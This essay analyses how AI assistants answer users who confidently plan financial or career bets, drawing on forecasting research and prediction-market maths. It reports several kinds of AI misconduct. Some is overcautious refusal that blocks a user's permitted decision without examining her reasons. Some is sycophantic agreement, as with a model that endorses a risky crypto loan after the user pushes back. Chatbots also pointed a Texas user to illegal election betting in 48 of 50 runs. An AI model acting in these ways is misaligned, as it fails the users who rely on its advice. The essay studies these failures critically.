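# When an AI Assistant Should Cite the Unreliability of Forecasts to Discourage a User's Confident Bet

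## What is the argument, and when does an assistant use it?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude for advice, and much of that advice depends on predictions about the future. When a user is sure that something will happen and plans to stake money or a career on it, the assistant may reply that forecasting is hard and that even experts do it badly. This is mostly true in general, but it may or may not be good advice for a particular user facing a particular choice.

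A **bet** here is any choice that succeeds only if a belief about the future is right, such as wagering on an election or retraining for a profession one expects to boom. People bring many such choices to assistants. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a random sample of a million conversations, filtered to about 639,000 from unique users. Roughly 6% of those sought personal guidance, and within that group 26% concerned work and careers and 11% personal finance. Anthropic did not count how many involved a confident prediction, and nobody seems to have measured how often assistants answer such a prediction by citing experts' forecasting record. Claims about that reply therefore have to rely on related evidence.

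### Three users

In an invented example, a user tells an assistant that a bill will become law by the end of June, and she puts the chance at 80%. She has found an event contract selling for 40 cents that pays $1 if this happens and nothing if it does not. She wants to put $10,000 into it and asks how to place the order. The assistant answers that political experts barely beat chance at such forecasts, that the market price already reflects the news she is relying on, and that most people who trade these contracts lose money. It suggests that she reconsider, without asking why she thinks the chance is 80%.

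Her request is now an ordinary one. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* explains that event contracts trade on prediction markets, which in the United States register with the federal derivatives regulator. By late October 2026, people had wagered more than $50 million on a Texas Senate race on one such market, Kalshi. *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) used that race to test five chatbots, ten times each. The user in the test lived in Austin, wanted to bet $100 on the race, and asked for the odds and a place to bet. In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a betting venue, although Texas law prohibits betting on elections.

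Prem and Kshirsagar recorded whether each response quoted odds, named a platform and described the law. They did not record warnings about forecasting, so their test cannot show how often assistants give the discouraging reply. It does make it unlikely that merely mentioning a wager is enough to make an assistant withhold practical help. The user in their test expressed no opinion about who would win and was risking little. A large stake and a stated certainty seem more likely to trigger the discouraging reply, but this is a guess.

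The second user has a salaried job and has traded shares at a profit in his spare time for eight months. He is confident that the profits will continue and wants to resign to day-trade full time, buying and selling within the same day. The assistant may have learned its reply to him in training. *Mitigating Gambling-Like Risk-Taking Behaviors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a before-and-after example of a model asked what the stock market will do next week. Before the paper's training, the model predicted a rise and put a percentage on it. Afterward, it replied, "I cannot reliably predict short-term market movements," and recommended financial advisers and diversification. That is a sound answer to someone who wants a forecast, but this user hasn't asked for one. He has his own forecast and eight months of results to support it, and the trained reply would address neither.

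The third user wants to stop paying into a pension because they expect AI to transform the economy so soon that money locked away for thirty years will hardly matter. This case has real counterparts. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese (2026) discusses Elon Musk's vision of machines producing so much, so cheaply, that people need far less money to live, and responds that a saver's pay and biggest bills matter more than cheaper services. Wilkins (2026), in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement*, reports that the AI safety researcher Nate Soares has stopped saving for retirement, though his reason is that he expects AI to wipe out humanity.

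Annapurna (2026) posted *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?* on the discussion forum LessWrong, and one commenter replied that a person who sees an 80% chance of being dead in two years still needs a plan for the other 20%. The commenter did not dispute the forecast or mention experts. Because the advice accepts the person's belief and addresses how much they stake on it, an assistant can give it in all three cases.

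### Measuring the bet and measuring the forecaster

Much of the confusion in the assistant's reply comes from mixing up numbers that describe a bet with numbers that describe a forecaster.

The **implied probability** of a bet is the chance of the event at which the bet, at the offered price, breaks even on average before fees. For a contract that pays $1, it equals the price, so a contract trading at $0.40 implies a 40% chance, an example given by the investment firm Fidelity. At that price, the contract buyer's $10,000 buys 25,000 contracts, which pay $25,000 if the bill passes, and 40% of $25,000 is the $10,000 she paid. Bookmakers' odds convert in the same way. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (Aldous and Bruss, 2023) uses the example of a $7 bet on a horse at 4-to-1 against, which wins $28 or loses the $7. This is equivalent to buying 35 contracts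 at $0.20 each, so the implied probability is 20%.

Fees raise the chance of winning that a buyer needs to break even. In an example from the exchange operator CME Group's *Start trading Prediction Markets*, a buyer who pays 45 cents for a contract earns $1 minus the price and fees if right, and loses the price and fees if wrong. If fees came to 2 cents on a 40-cent contract, the buyer would need a 42% chance to break even.

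**Edge** is the true probability of an event minus its implied probability. If the bill's true chance is 55%, the buyer's edge is 15 percentage points. If it is 35%, her edge is minus 5, and she is overpaying. Nobody can look up the true chance, so Aldous and Bruss distinguish the implied, true and perceived probabilities. The contract buyer's perceived advantage is 80 minus 40, or 40 points, regardless of how good her reasons are. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026), on software agents that trade in prediction markets, uses the term differently. Its "raw edge" is the agent's own estimate minus the price, which is a perceived advantage and may not be an edge at all.

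The pension saver has no price to look at, but the choice still has a break-even point. Aldous and Bruss give the example of someone who must choose between an outdoor and an indoor wedding venue months ahead. The chance of rain at which the two are equally good depends only on how much the planner would value each of the four possible results. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a saver who stops contributing gains one unit of well-being if AI transforms the economy in time and loses nine if it does not. Stopping then breaks even at 90%, because 0.9 × 1 equals 0.1 × 9, so a saver who is 80% sure should keep paying in. A saver with a generous state pension, or a pressing use for the money now, would break even at a lower probability.

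The other two measures describe the forecaster. **Calibration** is how closely her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If the contract buyer is well calibrated and has called 50 events 80% likely, about 40 of them should have happened. If only 30 did, the events she called 80% likely happened 60% of the time. People who keep records can correct for such a gap. In an example from Aldous and Bruss, a forecaster finds that only 15% of the events she called 20% likely occur, and from then on says 15% where she would have said 20%.

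The **Brier score**, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the mean squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast that a bill will pass scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. Answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25 each time, and "chance" can mean this score in the claim that experts barely beat chance. Someone who always says 80% and is right 80% of the time averages 0.16.

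Such scores can show who is better at forecasting one-off events, like the passage of a bill, but only over many questions. If one person said 60% and another 40% for a single event, the outcome does not settle who judged better. Aldous and Bruss show that if the true probability is *p* and the forecast is *q*, the expected score on a question is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term depends only on the event, so it is the same for everyone who answers. The second is the forecaster's squared error. Comparing two people's totals on the same questions therefore shows, in the long run, who is more accurate, even though nobody ever learns the true probabilities.

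However, it can take many questions for the better forecaster's advantage to show. In one of their calculations, a forecaster whose typical error is 15 points competes against one whose typical error is 20, and the better forecaster wins a 100-question contest only about three times in four. One correct call about a bill is very weak evidence of skill, and eight months of trading profits may not be much stronger.

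Experts' calibration and Brier scores don't show whether anyone has an edge over the market, because neither measure takes the market price into account. A forecaster who simply repeats the market price will be well calibrated if the market is, but will have no edge. A person with mediocre scores can still hold an underpriced contract.

### Three arguments in one reply

The assistant's answer to the contract buyer combined three arguments as if they were one. The **unpredictability argument** is that nobody can forecast this well, so you can't either. The **market-price argument** is that the price already reflects what is known, so you probably have no edge. The **base-rate argument** is that most people who make this kind of bet lose. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases.

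The three arguments are about forecasters, a price, and the people who have made similar bets before. Each could be true while the other two are false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A study of political experts, for example, doesn't show how day traders fare after costs. Not all three arguments apply to every user, either. The base-rate argument fits the day trader, but the market-price argument hardly applies to the pension saver, because there is no quoted price for the belief in question.

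Two of these arguments conflict. If nobody could forecast legislation, the traders who set the price couldn't either, and there would be no special reason to trust a price of 40 cents. The market-price argument works only if somebody is good at forecasting. Human advisers who use it tend to say so openly. Kiplinger's *Stop Betting on Prediction Markets*, from October 2026, warns readers that they could be up against traders with access to AI and possibly to inside information. This means that the other side may forecast better than the reader, which is different from claiming that no one can forecast.

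### Informing a decision or stopping it

A true remark about the unreliability of forecasts can help a user examine her bet or merely discourage it. Suppose the assistant tells the contract buyer that experts have a poor record on political events, then asks what her 80% estimate rests on, how her earlier predictions turned out and what losing $10,000 would do to her. She may then lower her estimate, reduce her stake, or go ahead with better reasons than she had. The remark alone can only make her stop, because it gives her no information about this contract. The assistant could have used the same words whether the price was 10 cents or 75.

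An assistant can fail a confident user in two opposite ways. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes the answer less accurate. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a user who plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. After the model objects, the user replies that they have tested their strategies on past data, have an exit plan, and want only help finding a good loan rate. The sycophantic response says the user has clearly thought it through and lists lenders, although only the user's tone has changed and the model has not examined any of the tests. The opposite failure is to reply only that no one can predict cryptocurrency prices, which also ignores the tests.

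This kind of pressure makes sycophancy more common. Anthropic found it in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations, and in 18% of those in which the user pushed back. One of its examples is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which is close to what the day trader would like to hear. The harm may compound for people who are already sure of themselves. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports earlier research in which agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their views, and the same people rated the agreeable answers as better.

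The opposite failure is to talk the user out of a good bet. *Position* (2025), a paper about health advice, describes this failure as giving too much weight to harmlessness, and sycophancy as giving too much to being friendly and helpful. It also cites work by Ouyang and colleagues on how a model's trained caution might suppress economically valuable risk-taking. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how using AI models can disempower people, likewise labels uncritical agreement separately from directive advice that bypasses the user's own judgment. An assistant that cites the experts to end the discussion comes close to giving such directive advice, even if it never says "you should not".

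OpenAI has had to try to correct both faults. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that users found absurdly flattering, according to Axios' *AI sycophancy* (2025). Less than a year later, OpenAI conceded in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that its previous model could come across as "overly cautious or preachy". Its example was a question about archery, to which the older model responded with a long preamble about what it could not help with. The admission shows that over-caution is real, but not that it extends to financial advice.

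It is unknown which failure is more common when users are confident in a bet. One result suggests that models tend to drop caution when giving practical advice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) tested whether four models kept their caveats about cause and effect. The models kept them in 92 to 100% of academic contexts, but in only 7 to 18% of contexts where the user wanted practical advice. However, a model could easily drop caveats about causes while still warning that forecasts are unreliable.

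## How bad is the forecasting record, and in which direction does it err?

The claim that political experts barely beat chance comes from a single study. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected experts' predictions for about twenty years and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. His finding is an average over many kinds of questions and experts, but later work shows that some people forecast far better than others, and that most of the recent errors in forecasting AI progress have been in the same direction.

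### Tetlock's experts

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends", according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They included economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He asked them for probabilities on questions inside and outside their own fields, such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same, and whether a Republican or a Democrat would win the presidency. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. His later accounts, including Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the number at about 28,000. The larger figure probably counts a separate probability for each possible outcome, which roughly triples the total because many questions had three.

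He then compared the experts with several mechanical methods, including random guessing, which gives every outcome the same probability, and simple extrapolation, which always predicts more of the same. The average expert did slightly better than guessing and slightly worse than extrapolation, and formal statistical models did better than all of them. Tschoegl and Armstrong report that when the question was whether things would get better, stay the same or get worse, the forecasters frequently did worse than if they had given each outcome one chance in three.

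Overconfidence explains much of why knowledgeable people can forecast no better than someone who knows nothing. Tetlock called it his major finding in an interview, Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, and said that events to which the experts gave a 90% chance happened about 70% of the time. Suppose an expert says 90% about a long series of yes-or-no events and 70% of them happen. Her average Brier score is 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% every time. Had she said 70%, she would have achieved a better score of 0.21, so her overconfidence cancelled the benefit of what she knew about the events.

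So an expert who scores near chance may still have useful information but make forecasts that are too extreme, an error whose direction and rough size can be measured. The experts' clearest errors were at the extremes. According to a library catalogue's review of *Superforecasting*, a later book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events that experts said had little or no chance of happening did happen, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. This is the most relevant part of the study for a user who is sure of something, because it gives a reason to lower a confident estimate, whereas "experts barely beat chance" sounds like a reason to discard it.

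Tetlock also sorted the experts by how they reasoned, into "hedgehogs" and "foxes". Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to everything and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes drew on many sources and talked in probabilities. Gardner and Tetlock say that random guessing would have soundly beaten the hedgehogs, while the foxes beat guessing and sometimes even extrapolation, though not by much. The two groups did not differ in political ideology, qualifications or access to classified information.

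Foxes and hedgehogs also reacted differently to being wrong. Tetlock used the probabilities experts had stated beforehand to calculate how much a surprising event should change their minds. According to Jason Collins's blog post *Expert Political Judgment*, foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. This could help an assistant assess a particular user, since someone who can say what would change their mind, and has changed it before, resembles the foxes.

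### Tetlock's objection to the joke

Tetlock's study became famous for the joke that the average expert was about as accurate as a chimpanzee throwing darts, an image he had used himself and later regretted. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Gardner, explains that the average expert did little better than guessing on many of the questions, but not all of them. Experts beat chance most easily on questions that looked one year ahead, and their accuracy fell toward chance at three to five years. People retold this as "all expert forecasts are useless", which the book calls nonsense. The misreading was useful to the British politician Michael Gove, who cited the research during the Brexit debate, when most experts opposed his position.

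How bad experts look also depends on the questions they are asked. In *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, published on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock's questions were too hard for the experts and too easy for the chimpanzees (random guessers). Tetlock left out what he called "dumb questions", which experts would almost always have answered correctly. He also divided the possible answers into reasonable categories, so a random guess could never be absurd. Tetlock has conceded the general point, warning in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2016) that a researcher can make people look terrible by asking impossible questions, or excellent by asking easy ones. A finding that "experts barely beat chance" therefore depends as much on the questions as on the experts.

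Caplan points out that in the book's one major comparison with laypeople, psychology undergraduates at Berkeley did far worse than the experts, and worse than chance. Tschoegl and Armstrong say that the experts barely outperformed informed non-experts, if at all. These results can both be true if knowledge improves forecasts only up to a point. Gardner and Tetlock put that point at about the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, and say that doctorates and professorships add almost nothing beyond it. A user who follows a subject closely may therefore forecast about as well as an expert, while one who has just become interested in it may do much worse.

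### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's early work showed how forecasters did when they worked alone. In 2011 a US intelligence research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, began a tournament to find out how much better they could do. For four years, research teams submitted daily probabilities on the same set of nearly 500 questions about world affairs. Most questions were about events more than a month and less than a year away. One was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear device before the end of the year. Tetlock and his colleague Barbara Mellers led one of the five teams, the Good Judgment Project, which gathered more than a million forecasts from volunteers.

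According to Tetlock and Gardner, the Good Judgment Project beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. After two years the agency dropped the other teams. However, these figures are for a combined forecast. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, explains that the team pooled its volunteers' answers and then pushed the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. A user forecasting alone shouldn't expect the accuracy of a forecast pooled from thousands of people.

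Individual scores are a better guide to what one person can do. Kokotajlo reports that in the tournament's second year, random guessing would have scored 0.53 and the best forecaster scored 0.14. The tournament used Brier's original scale, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so its scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those on the 0-to-1 scale. On the 0-to-1 scale, random guessing would have scored about 0.27 and the best forecaster about 0.07. A forecaster in the middle of the field scored roughly 0.16, the same as someone who is 80% confident in every answer and right 80% of the time. The organizers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%, so forecasters could not earn these scores by predicting near-certain outcomes.

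*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years and found that skill was surprisingly consistent, which suggests that the best forecasters were not simply lucky. Each year the project named the top 2% of its volunteers **superforecasters**, a term now used for people selected for top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. About 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next, by Kokotajlo's account; chance alone would have kept about 2%. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* adds that their accuracy stayed high two years in a row, although exceptional scores would usually be expected to fall back toward the average.

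Few of these people were public experts. Bill Flack, who features in *Superforecasting*, had retired from the US Department of Agriculture and answered about 300 questions from his home in Nebraska. But the volunteers were not a cross-section of the public. Mellers and colleagues required a bachelor's degree and about two hours of tests, and almost two-thirds of their participants had some postgraduate training. The most accurate forecasters were better at spotting patterns, more open-minded and better informed about politics, and they revised their forecasts more often. Part of the skill can be taught. A tutorial that took about an hour to read improved accuracy by roughly 10% over a tournament year.

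Some people, then, can forecast political questions well a few months ahead. A particular user may still forecast badly, but the user's past predictions are worth checking, because in the tournament a scored record was a good guide to later accuracy. Few people have such a record, and without one neither the user nor the assistant knows how the user's accuracy compares with other forecasters'.

### Distance, pace of change and feedback

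Forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they look, and some people's accuracy falls faster than others'. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that superforecasters in a forecasting tournament were about as accurate looking 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were looking 80 days ahead. The tournament did not test forecasts much further ahead than that. He added that in his earlier work, hardly anyone forecasting five years ahead did appreciably better than chance, and those who did were no better than simple extrapolation.

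Experts can sometimes forecast more than five years ahead. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored predictions that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about slow changes, namely which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which national borders would move. Some of the predictions could not be scored until 2022. Over periods of up to 25 years, specialists in nuclear proliferation beat generalists at predicting its spread, but specialists in borders had no such advantage. The researchers describe their data as weak, because the samples were small and the forecasters had little time to think. The study therefore shows only that some long-range forecasting is possible, but this still counts against a flat claim that nobody can see decades ahead. Accuracy seems to depend on how fast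 the subject changes as well as how far away the date is.

Tetlock and colleagues also describe a well-established tendency to underestimate how quickly a small risk adds up over a long horizon. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Many people give an answer much closer to 1%. In his Wharton interview, Tetlock said more generally that people expect too much change in the short run and too little in the long run.

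Weather forecasting shows how well people can predict under favourable conditions. Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals studied, alongside expert bridge players. Weather forecasts are reliable a few days ahead but, according to Gardner and Tetlock, little better than a coin flip beyond a week. Weather forecasters know where that limit lies because they make explicit predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right.

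Economists who forecast recessions have no such advantage. Gardner and Tetlock write of economists' "nearly perfect failure to predict recessions" but give no figures. Recessions are usually years apart, so an economist sees only a few in a career, and each may have different causes. Economists mostly err by predicting continued growth. A rule that always predicts more of the same makes this mistake too. It scores well on average because it is right in most years, but it misses every recession. A good average score therefore doesn't show that a forecaster can predict the one event that would ruin a particular bet.

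In 2009, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough for a person to learn its patterns, and the person must have had long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. An experienced firefighter who senses that a floor is about to give way may meet both conditions, but someone who picks shares or predicts politics years ahead usually does not. People can feel sure of a judgment in either kind of environment, so an expert's confidence is not one of the conditions.

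Geopolitical forecasting meets these conditions poorly. Mellers and colleagues point out that the situation keeps changing and that feedback on most questions is slow, yet some of their participants became very good at it. One likely reason is that the tournament supplied part of what was missing by asking hundreds of precise questions and scoring every answer. The conditions are most useful for judging hunches, and careful, scored forecasting may still succeed where hunches fail.

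### When AI forecasts ran ahead of events

Forecasters have made large errors in both directions about AI, the subject of the pension saver's bet. The famous early forecasts were too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, thought that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". Another founder, Marvin Minsky, wrote in 1967 that people would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Five years later hospitals were still training and hiring radiologists. A medical student who had rejected radiology on his advice would have made the kind of career bet that people now bring to assistants.

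These examples show that leading experts can be far too optimistic about their own field. They don't show how often this happened, since people remember these forecasts for failing. A fair count would be hard to make. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into past long-range forecasts and found many too imprecise to score. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the software engineer Dan Luu recalls that he reviewed the predictions of well-known futurists in 2022 and found them generally wrong.

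That essay is about the opposite error. Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry, said in a November 2024 talk that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue grew 22% in both 2024 and 2025. Luu's collection covers only one critic, but confident predictions that AI will disappoint can clearly be as wrong as those that it will amaze.

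### When events ran ahead of AI forecasts

Surveys are better evidence than famous quotations, because researchers record everyone's answer before the outcome is known. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, so the forecasts were too early as often as they were too late.

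Grace repeated the survey in 2022, mostly with different researchers. Alexander counted nine milestones that came earlier than predicted and none that came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the researchers' 90% confidence range. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. For example, an AI had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. Alexander suspects that many respondents gave a number of years that sounds right for a hard problem, such as five or ten, instead of predicting a date, and gave much the same number whenever someone asked. Their answers would then look accurate in one survey and much too slow in the next.

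Even the balanced result from 2016 has held up poorly. Those researchers did not expect AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

Professional forecasters did no better. In 2022, superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score. That gives the forecast a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. One such miss proves little, since even a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally see a 2% event happen, but this one was part of a pattern.

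The 2025 survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, gives a more balanced picture. Most participants were early in AI careers, and half of all 421 expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecasters expected |
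|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 62% | 82% | too little |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | too little |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too little |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 = human expert baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
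| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% | too much |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | too much |

The revenue forecast was the worst of the underestimates. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple within a year, but tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. This group was unusually excited about AI and still underestimated how much customers would pay for it. The same people expected the public to worry about technology more than three times as much as it did. Their errors depended on whether the question was about a machine's abilities, a company's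 sales or public opinion.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores forecasts against the eighteen months up to October 2026. AI experts underestimated progress, and superforecasters and the general public underestimated it by more. Todd, who writes about AI and careers, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026.

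These misses are correlated. AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last or fall back. His forecasts often split the difference, but the faster pace continued. Anyone who expected even a partial slowdown would have underestimated progress on many questions at once. Twenty such misses are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than twenty unrelated ones.

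Some people did expect AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes AI improving so fast that it far surpasses humans within a few years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), a review by two of those forecasters, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Revenue slightly beat their forecast. Todd cites a more recent estimate of 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts even though it was too fast. He also found that the leaders of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. By his estimate, what they promised within six months tended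 to arrive in six to eighteen.

Forecasters still disagree about whether AI needs special treatment. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI an anomaly because forecasting methods that work in other fields seem to break down there. As recently as summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Alexander adds that some experts see no problem to explain. The history supports some caution, because the direction of error has changed before. The field's founders predicted much faster progress than occurred, researchers' 2016 forecasts looked balanced for several years, and their 2022 forecasts were much too slow. Correcting for underestimation now assumes that the most recent error will continue.

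### Which record fits which user?

The contract buyer is asking about a bill with a deadline a few months away. Tetlock and Gardner say people can improve their accuracy on a very similar question, whether a legislature will approve a treaty. An assistant can truthfully tell her that skilled forecasters do much better than chance on questions like hers, but that political experts who feel 90% sure have been right about 70% of the time. The assistant should treat the deadline as a separate question, because people often foresee an event without foreseeing its date. US intelligence analysts knew for years that Tunisia and Egypt were unstable, but the 2011 uprisings still surprised them.

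For the day trader, the pessimistic view of forecasting is much closer to the truth. Tetlock and Gardner give the value of Google's shares a week ahead as an example of something even a very good forecaster will probably predict badly. The trader's eight months of profits are a limited track record, because nobody scored the predictions behind them.

The pension saver's belief combines a forecast of AI's abilities with a forecast of their economic effects, and these two kinds of forecast have different records. Most forecasters have lately underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve, so experts' poor record supports the saver's belief at least as much as it counts against it. On the economy, Todd reports that most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and they were right. Neither record covers more than a few years, and the saver's pension has thirty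 years to run.

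## What does an unreliable forecast imply for a bet?

Whether to take a bet depends on how the chance of winning compares with the price. The woman who wants to buy contracts on the bill thinks it has an 80% chance of passing. At 40 cents a contract, she would still have an edge if her estimate were 25 points too high.

A bettor can profit even when her forecast is less accurate than the market's. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who puts a 60% event at 90% when the price is 50 cents. Her forecast is off by 30 points and the price by only 10, yet each contract she buys earns 10 cents on average. In a yes-or-no contract, anyone more accurate than the price will pick the side that is profitable on average, but a less accurate forecaster can pick it too.

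Accuracy doesn't guarantee a profit either. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes a study by Joshua Della Vedova in which the more accurate traders were not the more profitable ones. They had usually bought when the price already reflected what they knew.

### Ignorance on both sides of the trade

When the buyer pays 40 cents for a contract that the bill will pass, someone else pays 60 cents for the opposite contract. That person profits on average only if the bill's chance of failing is above 60%, so they are relying on a forecast too. The unpredictability argument weakens both people's confidence equally. If experts set the price, it also weakens the reason to trust the price. It therefore gives the buyer no reason to think that the other person has the better bet.

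Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a blog essay about the dangers of AI, criticizes the reasoning that because nobody can predict what will happen, things will be fine. An assistant reasons similarly if it concludes that a user should keep their money where it is because nobody can predict the outcome. The essay adds that a person with no information about a statement should give it a 50% chance of being true. Taken literally, this rule would make a contract at 40 cents a bargain for someone who knew nothing about the bill.

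That reasoning doesn't justify buying, because people know something about bills. A bill may need several votes, and any of them can run late. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (Langosco, 2023) distinguishes situations where things go right by default from those where they go wrong by default. Modern aviation is the first kind, because an accident usually takes several independent failures. A bill with a deadline may be the second kind. If so, obstacles the buyer hasn't thought of are a reason to lower her estimate. But an assistant that points this out is making a forecast about the bill, and the buyer can check and dispute it.

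The unpredictability argument is sound when neither the buyer nor the seller knows anything useful about the outcome. The contract is then a gamble with a fee, and a cautious person has no reason to take it. The assistant therefore has to find out what the buyer knows before relying on the argument.

### The price as a forecast

The market-price argument assumes that one forecast, the price, is good, and the evidence mostly supports this. In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2025) examined more than 300,000 contract prices on Kalshi and found that they predicted outcomes fairly well, and better as the closing date approached. Cheap contracts won less often than their prices implied, and expensive ones slightly more often. The errors were small in the middle of the price range. The paper's fitted line implies an average loss of less than half a cent on a 40-cent contract, before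 fees.

Prices can be this good even if most traders forecast badly. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) analyses a market in which every trader chooses stakes by a standard formula. The price is then the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Traders who forecast well grow richer, so their beliefs count for more. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites research finding that a small minority of skilled accounts drives the accuracy of prices on the prediction market Polymarket.

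In theory, the unreliability of forecasts can be a decisive argument against a bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that a rational trader facing other rational traders should give her own opinion no weight, because the price is at least as informative. They also cite an online sports prediction contest in which the average of all the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants. Someone who disagrees with a crowd should expect to be wrong more often than their confidence suggests.

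A market price can differ from traders' average belief, though. Bürgi and colleagues cite a model by Charles Manski in which traders put all their money on whichever side they favour. In that model, a price of *c* is compatible with an average belief anywhere between *c*² and 2*c* − *c*², so at a price of 40 cents the average belief could be anywhere from 16% to 64%. *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets* (2024) describes an extreme case in which every trader is certain, about half of them that the event will happen and half that it won't. The slightest imbalance then drives the price to zero or one, while the average belief stays near 50%. The case for trusting prices therefore rests on their past accuracy, which varies between markets.

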